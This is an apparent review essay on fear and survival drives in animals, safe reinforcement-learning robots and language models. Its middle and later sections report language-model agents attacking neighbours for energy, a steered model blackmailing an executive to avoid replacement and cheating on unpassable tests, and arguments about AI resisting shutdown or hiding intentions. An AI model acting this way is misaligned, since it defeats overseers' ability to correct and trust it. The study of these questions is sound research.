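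*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a limit of zero where a violation means a wrecked robot or a car accident. Any other limit is an arbitrary choice of acceptable risk, and no single number suits every task. To make progress, agents need an amount of violation of about 17 in the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 in a task called PointPush, and well below 1 in tasks about speed or moving in circles. These figures also suggest how many mistakes an agent might need to make before it can meet a limit of zero, which may be the right limit for a finished robot.

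A stricter method checks or converts each action before it reaches the motors. One such system, ATACOM, turns whatever action the agent chooses into a movement that respects the robot's known limits. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers have used ATACOM to fine-tune policies on a real robot that plays air hockey, a fast game with plenty of contact. ATACOM slows learning, especially at the start, because it stops the agent from exploring freely. If the designer doesn't know the limits and the robot has to estimate them from data, the agent may explore even less.

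Other systems step in only when something looks wrong. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds a warning system from human feedback and switches the robot to a backup safety mode when the warning goes off. Rather like the mouse, the robot behaves flexibly most of the time and has a ready-made response for emergencies. For self-driving cars, *Brain-SAD* (2026) places a changing "fear-oriented" constraint on a pair of policies.

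Some recent methods are designed to keep an agent safe during training as well as afterwards, but they depend on the policy it starts with. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that, with high probability, keeps violations within a limit throughout training if the first policy is already safe. If it isn't, violations only fall to that limit over time. For a robot that learns in the real world, a safe first policy has the same role as an animal's innate response to threats. Policies trained in simulation with this method transferred directly to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone, and the drone flew between waypoints without collisions.

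That first policy can come from simulation. *SLAC* (2025) trains a simulated robot to develop a set of basic movements before the robot learns any task on real hardware. A safety reward penalises large actions, abrupt changes, collisions and excessive force, and the same reward worked for every environment and task tested. The robot therefore starts real-world training with these movements and has to learn when to use them, as prey do in Fanselow's account.

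### Fixed costs and motives without rewards

Yann LeCun's 2022 plan for autonomous AI, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives built-in drives a central place. An intrinsic cost module, which learning can't change, measures the agent's present discomfort. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. The agent also learns a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and picks the plan with the least predicted discomfort.

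This division resembles Byrnes's steering and learning subsystems. It would let a robot avoid the risky route without first having an accident, provided that its world model included the 2% chance of destruction and its fixed cost module treated destruction as bad. Because that module is fixed, the agent cannot learn to like damage, but experience also cannot correct any mistakes the designer made in specifying the cost.

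The philosopher Aaron Sloman argued in 2009 that some motives need no reward. An agent could contain a mechanism that creates a goal whenever it detects a certain condition, much as a reflex produces a movement. The agent would then use all its knowledge and planning to pursue the goal, without expecting to gain anything from it. Evolution could favour such a mechanism because animals that had it left more offspring, even if they could not represent that benefit.

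On this view, a looming disc might give the mouse the goal of reaching its nest, and the mouse would use what it has learned about the box to find the route. This is more flexible than a fixed link between the disc and running, because the mouse can go round an obstacle. One could also describe the same behaviour as seeking a reward for being in the nest, and it would be hard to tell the two explanations apart by watching the mouse. The difference matters to an engineer because a robot with a built-in goal doesn't need a history of penalties before it heads for safety. However, it will also keep heading for its shelter when there is a threat inside, unless something else can cancel the goal.

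### A field of reward function design

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (late 2025), Byrnes complains that hardly anyone studies what reward functions should contain. He says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on choosing the reward function and the rest on maximising it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers focus far more on how the brain learns from rewards than on the steering subsystem that supplies them. He calls LeCun's treatment of the intrinsic cost "cursory and flawed", but credits him with having a proposal at all.

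*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* gives the complaint some independent support. It applied eight simple checks to the reward functions in published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

Small differences in a reward function can matter a lot. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same if the program can punish only the lies it detects. His companion post, *Reward Function Design*, describes a version of this problem for fear. If only the sight of a spider brought a penalty, a person who knew one was nearby could close their eyes and feel better. Kanagawa and Doya's prey could similarly end their fear by turning their backs on the predator.

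Byrnes's learned predictor avoids this because its output feeds into the reward, so merely thinking of a spider can bring a penalty. Lipton and colleagues' fear model also feeds into the reward, but its only input is the current state, such as the image on the screen. For its output to depend on what the agent believes, it would need input from the agent's own network. Byrnes notes that reward functions with this kind of input are rare in reinforcement-learning research, although he thinks human social instincts depend on them.

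A well-chosen reward function explains only part of an agent's competence. Byrnes contrasts a person who learns to drive in about a week with the AI systems that took dozens of experts, 15 years and 5 billion dollars to develop. Commenters replied that the person already has years of experience of the world, and that people have spent more than a century redesigning cars and roads to suit human drivers, with tens of millions of deaths along the way. Someone with the same reward function but none of that preparation would be a terrible driver.

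### What each design leaves to learning

The designs divide the work between designer and agent in different places:

| Design | What the designer supplies | What the agent has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward with resets | A score for events and a simulator | Where the dangers are, by dying |
| Intrinsic fear | A way to recognise catastrophes afterwards | Which states come before them |
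| Fear from examples | Recordings of dangerous and safe behaviour | What else is similar, and how to reach the goal anyway |
| Pulse-based reward | Recordings of people's reactions | A policy that would keep a person calm |
| Homeostatic reward | Body variables and their set points | Which events and cues disturb them |
| Pavlovian guard | A set of withdrawal actions | Where pain occurs, and when to ignore the urge to withdraw |
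| Action filter | The limits, and how actions affect them | How to do the task within them |
| LeCun's architecture | A fixed cost | A model of the world and of future costs |
| Sloman's motives | A trigger and a goal | How to reach the goal |

An action filter can protect a robot on its first encounter with a danger, provided the designer knew about that danger. A fear model can learn about dangers that nobody listed, but only after something has gone wrong. Combining the two is difficult because a filter that prevents every catastrophe leaves the fear model with no examples to learn from. The designer could get around this by treating each blocked action as an example of danger, so that the robot would learn from near misses, as prey do from failed attacks.

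## Threat and self-preservation responses in language models

Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no fear model, set points or inherited threat circuit. In pretraining, developers first train them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of mostly human writing. In post-training, developers use further examples and reinforcement learning to turn them into useful assistants. Any response to danger must come from one of these stages.

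A response to danger could mean three things. A model may know that something is dangerous, for example that a certain dose of a painkiller can kill. It may act to avoid a danger, such as by steering a simulated character around poison. Or it may have an internal state that drives the avoidance, so that changing the state changes the behaviour. A robot that stops at the stairs because of a fixed rule avoids danger without such a state.

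### Is pretraining a substitute for evolution?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that pretraining doesn't give a model the sort of head start that evolution gives an animal. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, while an animal learns from the results of its own actions. Sutton doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, so the model has no standard against which experience could correct it. Patel objected that models trained to solve olympiad problems seem to have the goal of solving them. Sutton accepted this for mathematics but said that an agent has to learn about the physical world from the consequences of its actions.

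He would rather start with an agent that learns from reward, which for an animal means avoiding pain and gaining pleasure. He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. But a squirrel that began with only pain and a learning algorithm would have to survive its first few encounters with hawks to learn to avoid them.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, replied with the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he said the zebra can't have learned this through reinforcement learning, so evolution must have built it in, though he has no idea how DNA encodes it. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate human documents, which produces what Karpathy describes as a ghost rather than an animal. He called this pretraining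 "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

Patel objected that evolution mostly supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks pretraining also builds circuits for solving problems and learning from context. He would like to keep those circuits and remove much of the knowledge. The difference in size between language models and the human genome supports Patel. One of Patel's examples, a version of the model Llama 3, has 70 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they could hold almost 190 times as much information as the genome, so pretraining doesn't have to compress what it passes on nearly as much as evolution does.

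For threat avoidance, what natural selection and pretraining each select for matters more than size. Karpathy's *The space of minds* (2025) lists fear, anger and disgust among the survival heuristics that natural selection built into animals, whereas imitation of human text is the main influence on language models. Genes that make mice ignore hawks tend to disappear because hawks kill the mice that carry them. Pretraining rewards a network as much for correctly predicting that a soldier will charge as for predicting that a civilian will flee.

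Prey can't learn from an encounter that kills them, but a language model can learn from the many fatal encounters described in text. However, Lindström and colleagues' simulated animals could learn from another's death only because the programmers had scored it as bad. Pretraining attaches no such score, so reading about a death changes only the model's predictions. The model would probably learn a lot about danger and imitate how people behave around it, but it is much less clear whether it would also acquire a motive to survive.

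### Agents that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight language models in control of simulated agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and each food source supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

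When food was plentiful, agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced until their numbers made the experiment expensive. Masumori and Ikegami see this as a sign of an intrinsic reproductive drive. But the prompt listed reproduction among the few available actions, so a model with no such drive might well have tried it.

In a harsher test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food in the world. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and killing the other could roughly double that. In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, either along a safe path or across poison. The table gives the share of trials in which agents attacked in the no-food test and complied with the instruction in the treasure test.

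| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
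| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks the first empirical evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in such agents. But if each model had a general drive to survive, those that killed for energy should also have avoided the poison, and only GPT-4o clearly did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always obeyed the order to cross. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross but gave energy away in 83% of the starvation trials.

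The samples are also small. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. In six trials, a model with a true attack rate of 50% has about an 11% chance of attacking at least five times, and one with a true rate of 25% has about an 18% chance of never attacking. More trials would be cheap. A related study, *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), ran 570 simulations of 13 rounds each for under 30 dollars. Developers have released newer models since, so the table may not describe current ones.

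Another problem with the treasure test is that an agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure had no reason to cross the poison, even if it put no value on its own survival. The prompt warned only that an agent stepping on poison "will die soon". The models that complied in every trial usually moved about 14 squares north on the safe path but averaged fewer than 7 with poison in the way, perhaps because the poison killed them first.

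*The Energy Society* (2026) makes the resource more realistic by deducting the tokens each agent generates from its budget. Agents that use up their budget stop operating. Each day, the agents recommend actions to one another before choosing their own, and in the competitive version some of this advice was self-serving. Smaller models coped unexpectedly well with scarcity. The paper uses "survival" only as an analogy, which seems wiser than calling the behaviour an instinct.

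### Looking for fear inside a model

Behaviour alone can't show whether an internal state drives it. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for such states in one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, chose 171 emotion words, including "afraid", "calm" and "desperate". They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They then recorded the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce, as it processed the stories. For each emotion they calculated:

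emotion vector = average activation for that emotion − average activation across all emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vector is a direction in the network's activity, and they can measure how strongly any new text activates it.

The "afraid" vector was active when a user wrote that someone was breaking into their flat and their phone was almost dead, although the message did not mention fear. In another test, a user said they felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. The user sounded equally cheerful both times, so the vector must have reflected the danger and not the user's mood. These results show that the model can recognise a threat, but they do not show that the vectors affect its behaviour.

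To test that, Sofroniew and colleagues added or subtracted an emotion vector while the model was working, a method called steering. In one scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

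| Change to the model | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Some of the steered model's reasoning was openly about survival. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts, so more fear did not simply mean more self-preservation. Increasing the "angry" vector led to more blackmail up to a point, after which the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company and lose its leverage. In a separate test of how the model responds to users' mistaken beliefs, steering with the "afraid" vector made it harsher.

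The "desperate" vector also had a large effect when nothing threatened the model. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they steered it toward more desperation, its rate of cheating rose from about 5% to 70% across the range they tried. The model sometimes cheated without any sign of emotion in its written reasoning. The vector therefore seems to reflect pressure to reach any kind of goal, including avoiding replacement.

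The vectors also differ from an animal's emotional state in how long they last. The rats exposed to both the artificial owl and the shock remained more reactive the next day, whereas the vectors track whatever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. The same vectors represent emotions in the user, the assistant and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a signal of a character's lasting mood. The one they found worked on their test dialogues, but in ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content. A model can still use earlier text, so it could keep track of a mood without a continuously active signal.

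The vectors seem to come mostly from pretraining, since they responded similarly before and after post-training. But post-training made the assistant's responses gloomier and less exuberant. When a user asked how it felt about Anthropic withdrawing it, the pretrained version replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation, while the post-trained version said there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". One pair of answers is weak evidence, but it suggests that post-training can give a model apparent unease about being withdrawn.

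Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's own model, and they don't claim that it feels anything. In the commentary *how emotions affect llms*, Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether such results can teach us about emotion in biological brains.

### What could explain the behaviour?

In other tests, some models have resisted being shut down. Such behaviour has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be right.

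Masumori and Ikegami favour imitation as the explanation. Human writing is full of reasoning about how to stay alive, and a network trained to predict that writing can reproduce the reasoning when a situation calls for it. This fits the emotion vectors, which the model uses for any character. It also fits the fact that adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest instead that the model's aggression was genuine without that sentence and relaxed once the danger was only a game, but the rules were the same both times and the network was never at risk. Researchers could test the imitation explanation by describing the agent as a character that people rarely write as fearing death, such as an expendable probe. If the model is imitating, its avoidance should change with the character.

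A model might also protect itself because it can't finish a task if it is switched off. That could explain some of the blackmail, and it fits the link between desperation and cheating. It doesn't explain the attacks between starving agents, which had no task, unless the models inferred that they were supposed to stay alive. To test this, researchers could tell an agent that its replacement will finish the job equally well, or give it a task that its own removal would complete. A model that resists only so that the task gets done should then stop resisting.

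Ambiguous instructions could explain much of the simulation's results. The starving agents received rules about energy, killing and death, and a request to describe their "thoughts and feelings", but no goal. Many people would assume that the point was to survive. In the treasure test, the prompt did not say whether the agent could reach the treasure before dying or whether its death was acceptable. If the prompt stated both plainly and the agents then crossed, researchers would not need to suppose that the agents had a drive to live. GPT-4o-mini complied only half the time even on the safe path, so danger cannot explain all of its failures.

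A model with a self-preservation drive should keep avoiding its own end when the role, wording and task change, and even when instructions clearly permit it to die. To survive, it should also give up something it otherwise pursues, as a hungry animal gives up food when a predator is near. No experiment described here shows this pattern.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) comes closer to identifying a common cause. It links risky behaviour under threat to a "self-preservation" vector and reports that adjusting the vector changes the behaviour. But the vector might represent a type of character who will do anything to survive, rather than a motive the model has in every role. Researchers could test this by suppressing the vector. If the model stopped resisting replacement but could still write a convincing story about a frightened sailor, the vector would look more like a motive. If the sailors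 in its stories also became fearless, imitation would be the better explanation.

It would also help to know when in training the behaviour appears. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for staying in operation, but reinforcement learning might do so indirectly if interruptions reduce the model's reward. Developers keep copies of a model from different stages of training, so they could test each copy with the same threats. Avoidance already present after pretraining would suggest that it came from human text. If it grew during reinforcement learning, particularly on long tasks where an interruption reduces reward, the model would more likely have learned it from the consequences of its own actions.

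## Objections to giving artificial agents fear or a drive to survive

If a language model turned out to have a motive to survive, its developers would probably want to remove that motive. Yet some robot designs would deliberately include something similar, such as a penalty for damage or a target charge level for the battery. Critics worry that such a drive could make an agent resist the people who correct it, cause the wrong behavior when its environment changes, or make the agent suffer.

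### Survival as a means to an end

An agent may protect itself even if nobody gives it a drive to do so. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it can't play any more chess, so judged by that goal, letting this happen is one of the worst things it can do. A goal and some ability to foresee consequences are enough to make the robot protect itself, without any fear. Survival is then an instrumental goal, meaning a goal that helps it reach another.

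In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls angry objections from audience members. Some critics said his argument for basic AI drives applied only to evolved or emotional systems. But the argument relies on neither evolution nor emotion, and Omohundro also applies it to companies and bacteria. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to turn itself off.

An explicit survival drive would still add something, because it would keep working after survival had stopped being useful. Suppose a delivery robot values the number of parcels that arrive, whoever delivers them. It would deliver 10 more, while the newer robot due to replace it would deliver 12. On Omohundro's argument, the old robot should make way. If its designer has also made staying in operation worth 5 parcels, staying on is worth 15, and the robot has a reason to resist. (A robot that counts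 only its own deliveries would resist in both cases, so a lot depends on how the designer writes the goal.)

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that self-preservation is likely to arise mainly as an instrumental goal, but that people could also install it. Some might do so because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and others because they just want a more human-like companion. An AI with a strong drive to preserve itself would have reason to end its dependence on anyone who could turn it off, and to hide its goals while people were still more powerful. People might strike a bargain with it while it needed them, but the bargain would probably last only until it could do without them.

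### How far the argument reaches

Omohundro's argument may establish less than people take from it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks which choices an AI with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour. He finds biases towards keeping the same desires, leaving less to chance, and keeping more choices open for later, but no separate bias towards survival. Shutdown is very predictable but closes off later choices, so the second bias might favour it while the third opposes it.

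Before raising the problem of information inaccessibility, Alexander Turner worked with colleagues on a mathematical version of the argument. They showed that, under certain conditions, the best policies for most goals avoid shutdown because shutdown leaves the agent with no options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that avoiding shutdown is still a long way from taking power from humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they don't argue for this at length.

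Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar asked what a trained agent would do in an unfamiliar situation where it could either shut down or move on to other new states. They assumed that the agent was equally likely to have learned any reward function that fitted its training. When a function favours shutting down, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a new function. If the agent is far-sighted enough, this new function favours staying on. With nine such states to swap, at most one function in ten favours shutdown.

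In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the assumption is implausible. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because it's new, and current AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases. He adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so a choice that helps one goal may be bad overall. He also notes that in tests where language models resisted shutdown, clearer instructions often reduced or removed the resistance.

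Thorstad also points out that a request to shut down gives the robot information. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 90% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 points of harm. The plan is worth 9 − 5 = 4, which is more than the 0 it would get from shutting down. Then the operator asks the robot to stop. The operator probably knows something the robot doesn't, so the robot raises its estimate of the chance of harm to 50%. The plan is now worth 5 − 25 = −20, so the robot shuts down.

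However, if the designer has added a penalty of 30 for being off, shutting down is worth −30 and the robot carries on. An explicit fear of shutdown can therefore defeat a safeguard that would have worked without it. The safeguard also fails if the robot gives no weight to the harm, because the operator's request then only interferes with its goal.

### Agents with no stake in survival

*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes an AI that places no value on its own survival. That alone isn't enough. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't value its survival either, but it would still resist being switched off because it can't win games while off. The proposal therefore also prevents the AI from treating its own existence as a variable when it plans. But a robot that can't consider whether it will keep running has trouble planning when to recharge.

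Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried a milder version, which Thorstad describes. They trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, while still collecting as many coins as they could in the time they had. They measured the first part with a formula:

neutrality = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here *p* is the probability that the agent produces a run of a given length, and the sum covers every possible length. With two possible lengths, an agent that produces each half the time scores 1. An agent that produces the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always produces the longer run scores 0. The trained agents scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and coin collection.

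Thorstad thinks that making agents neutral about when they are shut down makes them much less effective. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before shutdown, or 100 if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness still gives the neutral agent the maximum score, because it does as well as possible in whatever time it has. They acknowledge that this isn't what people normally mean by useful.

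The problem is worse for the delivery robot with two routes, because the risky route earns twice as much as the safe one over any fixed number of passes. If the robot compares only lifetimes of equal length, it has no reason to take the safe route, even though the risky one destroys it on 2% of passes. A machine that does not avoid its own destruction is expensive to own and may endanger people nearby.

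In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says he thinks instrumental goals such as survival come from preferences about the future, particularly the distant future. An AI without such preferences would be safer in this respect but would get little done, and a less cautious company would soon build one that had them. People also have preferences about things other than the future, and human societies still developed science and a global economy. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI with a similar mix might also get enough done, though nobody yet knows how to design it.

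### Fearing damage but not correction

The best reply to the first objection may be to treat damage and shutdown separately. A designer could penalise the robot for hitting people, breaking property or wrecking itself, but not for being off after an authorised operator presses the switch. Leaving out that penalty isn't enough, because the robot still loses future reward when it is stopped. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot on the safe route has an expected reward of 100 points from future passes, and it loses all of them if the operator stops it.

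Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed giving the robot the 100 points it had expected to earn whenever it underwent an authorised shutdown. It would then gain nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown, but would still lose 100 points by driving off a ledge. But it would also gain nothing by keeping its off switch working. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called for agents that would also tend to repair their safety measures and preserve people's ability to correct them.

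Learning could blur the distinction again. If operators often run toward the robot just before an accident, a fear model like Lipton and colleagues' may learn to associate a running operator with danger, and the robot will start to avoid the people trying to stop it. To prevent this, the designer would have to include many harmless shutdowns in the training data.

### When the world changes

Chen and Macosko use caribou migration to illustrate what can go wrong with an inherited drive. Caribou time their seasonal migration by day length, while the plants they eat time their growth by temperature. Climate change has separated the two signals, but caribou still migrate by day length. It was presumably a reliable guide to food for a very long time, and the drive includes no mechanism for detecting that it no longer is.

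Better learning doesn't necessarily help. Chen and Macosko argue that if the reward function no longer suits the environment, the learning subsystem will pursue the wrong goals efficiently. A caribou that learned a faster route would still arrive at the wrong time. Similarly, a designer might give a robot a built-in fear of dark patches of floor because they are usually stairwells. If the robot's owner then bought a black carpet, the robot would learn to avoid it efficiently, even though the carpet is harmless.

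An agent can also earn reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Chen and Macosko mention an AI trained on a boat-racing game. It earned a higher score by going in circles and collecting power-ups than by winning the race. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes similar cases. An agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for moving closer to its goal, so it circled the goal indefinitely. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung because its learned reward function rewarded being there.

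They explain such failures with a simple model, which I'll present as a rescue robot. The robot waits for alarms, which come about once every 100 steps. When one comes, it goes to a person in a smoky room and loses 1 point for being in the smoke. It can then carry the person out, which earns 100 points, and go back to waiting. To help it learn, the designer replaces that penalty with a reward of 5 points for being at the person's side.

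| What the robot does | True score per step | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Carries each person out | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays beside the first person | −1 | 5 |

A robot that maximises its reward will therefore stand next to the first person forever, because it can collect 5 points on every step in the smoke. Rescues are worth far more, but the robot can make one only occasionally. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this kind of environment, even slightly confusing means with ends is enough to produce the worst possible policy.

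Fear is open to this problem because it makes a means into an end. The designer wants to prevent injury, but the fear signal responds to things that usually come before injury, so an agent can reduce the signal by covering its camera. Marklund and colleagues describe how the same problem could lead an agent to avoid shutdown. If the designer wants the agent to shut down and rewards it for steps towards doing so, the agent may stay on to keep taking those steps.

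There is a mathematical remedy for circling. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. Applied to fear, the rule is:

extra reward = fear before − γ × fear after

Without discounting, this is Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward with fear in place of the drive. Gains and losses cancel, so a robot can't accumulate reward by going round in circles. However, the best policy is also the same as it would be without fear. Such a signal could help a robot learn faster, but it couldn't make the short-sighted delivery robot give up the risky route. Fear can do that only by changing the agent's goals, and it could change them for the worse.

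Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can rewrite a drive as soon as they notice that it no longer fits, while caribou have to wait for natural selection. Chen and Macosko add that evolution built many opposing drives that check one another, and suggest that current AI lacks anything so elaborate. A rescue robot with a strong aversion to smoke, for example, might leave the room even if another drive inclined it to stay. But with more drives, more can go out of date, and engineers can replace them only if the agent accepts correction.

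Byrnes expects correcting an agent to become harder. At present, researchers train an agent, watch what it does, and switch it off to change the reward function if they don't like the result. A sufficiently capable agent could anticipate this and try to prevent it, for instance by hiding its intentions. An agent with an outdated fear would then resist having the fear removed as well as being switched off.

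### Would an artificial threat system hurt?

The remaining objection concerns what an agent might feel. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, known for his research on the amygdala, argues that scientists have caused confusion by calling the brain's threat circuits "fear circuits". In his view, circuits in regions such as the amygdala detect threats and produce freezing, flight and a racing heart, none of which requires a feeling. He thinks felt fear arises when the cortex combines signs of danger with memory and self-knowledge, so that the person becomes aware of being in danger.

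Some human evidence fits this distinction. People can react physically to a threatening picture shown too briefly to notice, while reporting no fear. A woman known as S.M. panicked when she breathed air with a high level of carbon dioxide, despite extensive damage to both amygdalas. If LeDoux is right, engineers could copy the looming detector, the escape threshold and conditioned freezing without creating fear in the ordinary sense.

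Fanselow and Zachary Pennington disagreed with LeDoux's division in 2018, arguing that a single fear system produces both the defensive behaviour and the feeling. If they are right about animals, a program with the same function wouldn't necessarily feel anything, but there would be less reason to assume that an agent could have the defensive circuit without the feeling.

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He worried that a mistake could create suffering on an enormous scale, because people can copy software. He proposed that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has negative states that it experiences as its own, and cannot recognise these experiences as only representations.

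Lipton and colleagues' fear model seems unlikely to meet these conditions for suffering, because it only predicts danger from a game screen. A robot that monitors its own body and plans for its own survival comes closer, because it would have a self-model and something like negative states about that self. It would still need to be conscious, and there is no agreed test for consciousness.

The opposing view is that a negative number in a reward function isn't pain. Suppose one robot receives 0 on ordinary steps and −1 for a collision, while another receives 1 on ordinary steps and 0 for a collision. If both run forever, the same policies are best for both, because the second robot gets one extra point on every step. It would be strange if that difference alone meant that the first robot suffered and the second didn't.

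The zero point does matter if the robot can end its run. The badly designed fear signal in the two-route example made every pass negative, so the robot's best policy was to get itself destroyed. That may be the closest thing in reinforcement learning to a life not worth living, but it doesn't show that the robot feels anything. The possibility that it does gives designers a second reason to let the fear signal fall when an agent does something safer, since the agent would then spend less time in a state that might be bad for it.

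More recent proposals mostly try to reduce the risk without a general ban. In 2025 Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas published principles for organisations whose research might create conscious AI, including limits on when they should try to create it. In August that year, Anthropic let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models had welfare. The company said it remained very uncertain whether the models mattered morally, but that one of them had shown "apparent distress" in tests. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued the same month that companies shouldn't build AI that seems to suffer or want to live, because people would believe that it really does.

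Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that strengthening a "desperate" vector in a model changed its behavior, which makes it harder to dismiss the question of whether models have feelings. But by LeDoux's distinction, a state can affect behavior in some of the ways desperation does without being a feeling. A model trained on millions of descriptions of suffering can also describe it well whether or not it suffers.

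### Maternal and social instincts

Some researchers would rather give AI concern for others than fear for itself. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, telling a conference in August 2025 that "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants". Fortune reports that he expects a superintelligent AI to have a strong desire to survive and gain control. He therefore wants to add a motive to make it care about people anyway.

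Hinton thinks attempts to keep such an AI permanently subservient will fail, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He offers a child and its mother as a case where a less intelligent being guides a more intelligent one. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told the same conference that this was "the wrong way to frame it", TMTPost (2025) reports. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

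Li has a point, because a baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but it can't make her hand over the scissors. An AI that cared for adults as a mother cares for a baby might refuse their order to shut down because it thought refusing was for their own good. In many animals, mothers are also selective about which young they care for, and they can be very aggressive towards anything that seems to threaten those young. A designer would have to decide whom the AI should treat as its child, and what it may do to other people to protect them.

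Hinton's proposal also needs a mechanism. Byrnes argues that an AI won't develop kindness unless something in its reward function leads to it. He points out that the game-playing program MuZero will produce random outputs forever if its reward is always zero. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting, and others that control aggression. Byrnes takes this as evidence that human friendship and compassion also depend on specific innate drives, which researchers might be able to work out and copy.

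The Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* describes Byrnes's distinction between "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI". Designers of the first try to give the AI the particular motives they want, while designers of the second give it something like human social drives and let its values develop from there. A kind upbringing wouldn't be enough without the right drives. Byrnes compares the AI to a child who moves to a distant city and, over the years, settles into whatever behaviour suits life there.

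Byrnes says that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject his view that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right that the cortex contains specialised inherited machinery, copying the drives in the hypothalamus might not be enough to reproduce human kindness. Human social instincts also include envy, revenge and favouritism, so copying them faithfully could make a powerful AI dangerous. A drive to care, like fear, needs cues, and if the cue is a smiling face, the AI might satisfy the drive with photographs of smiling faces.

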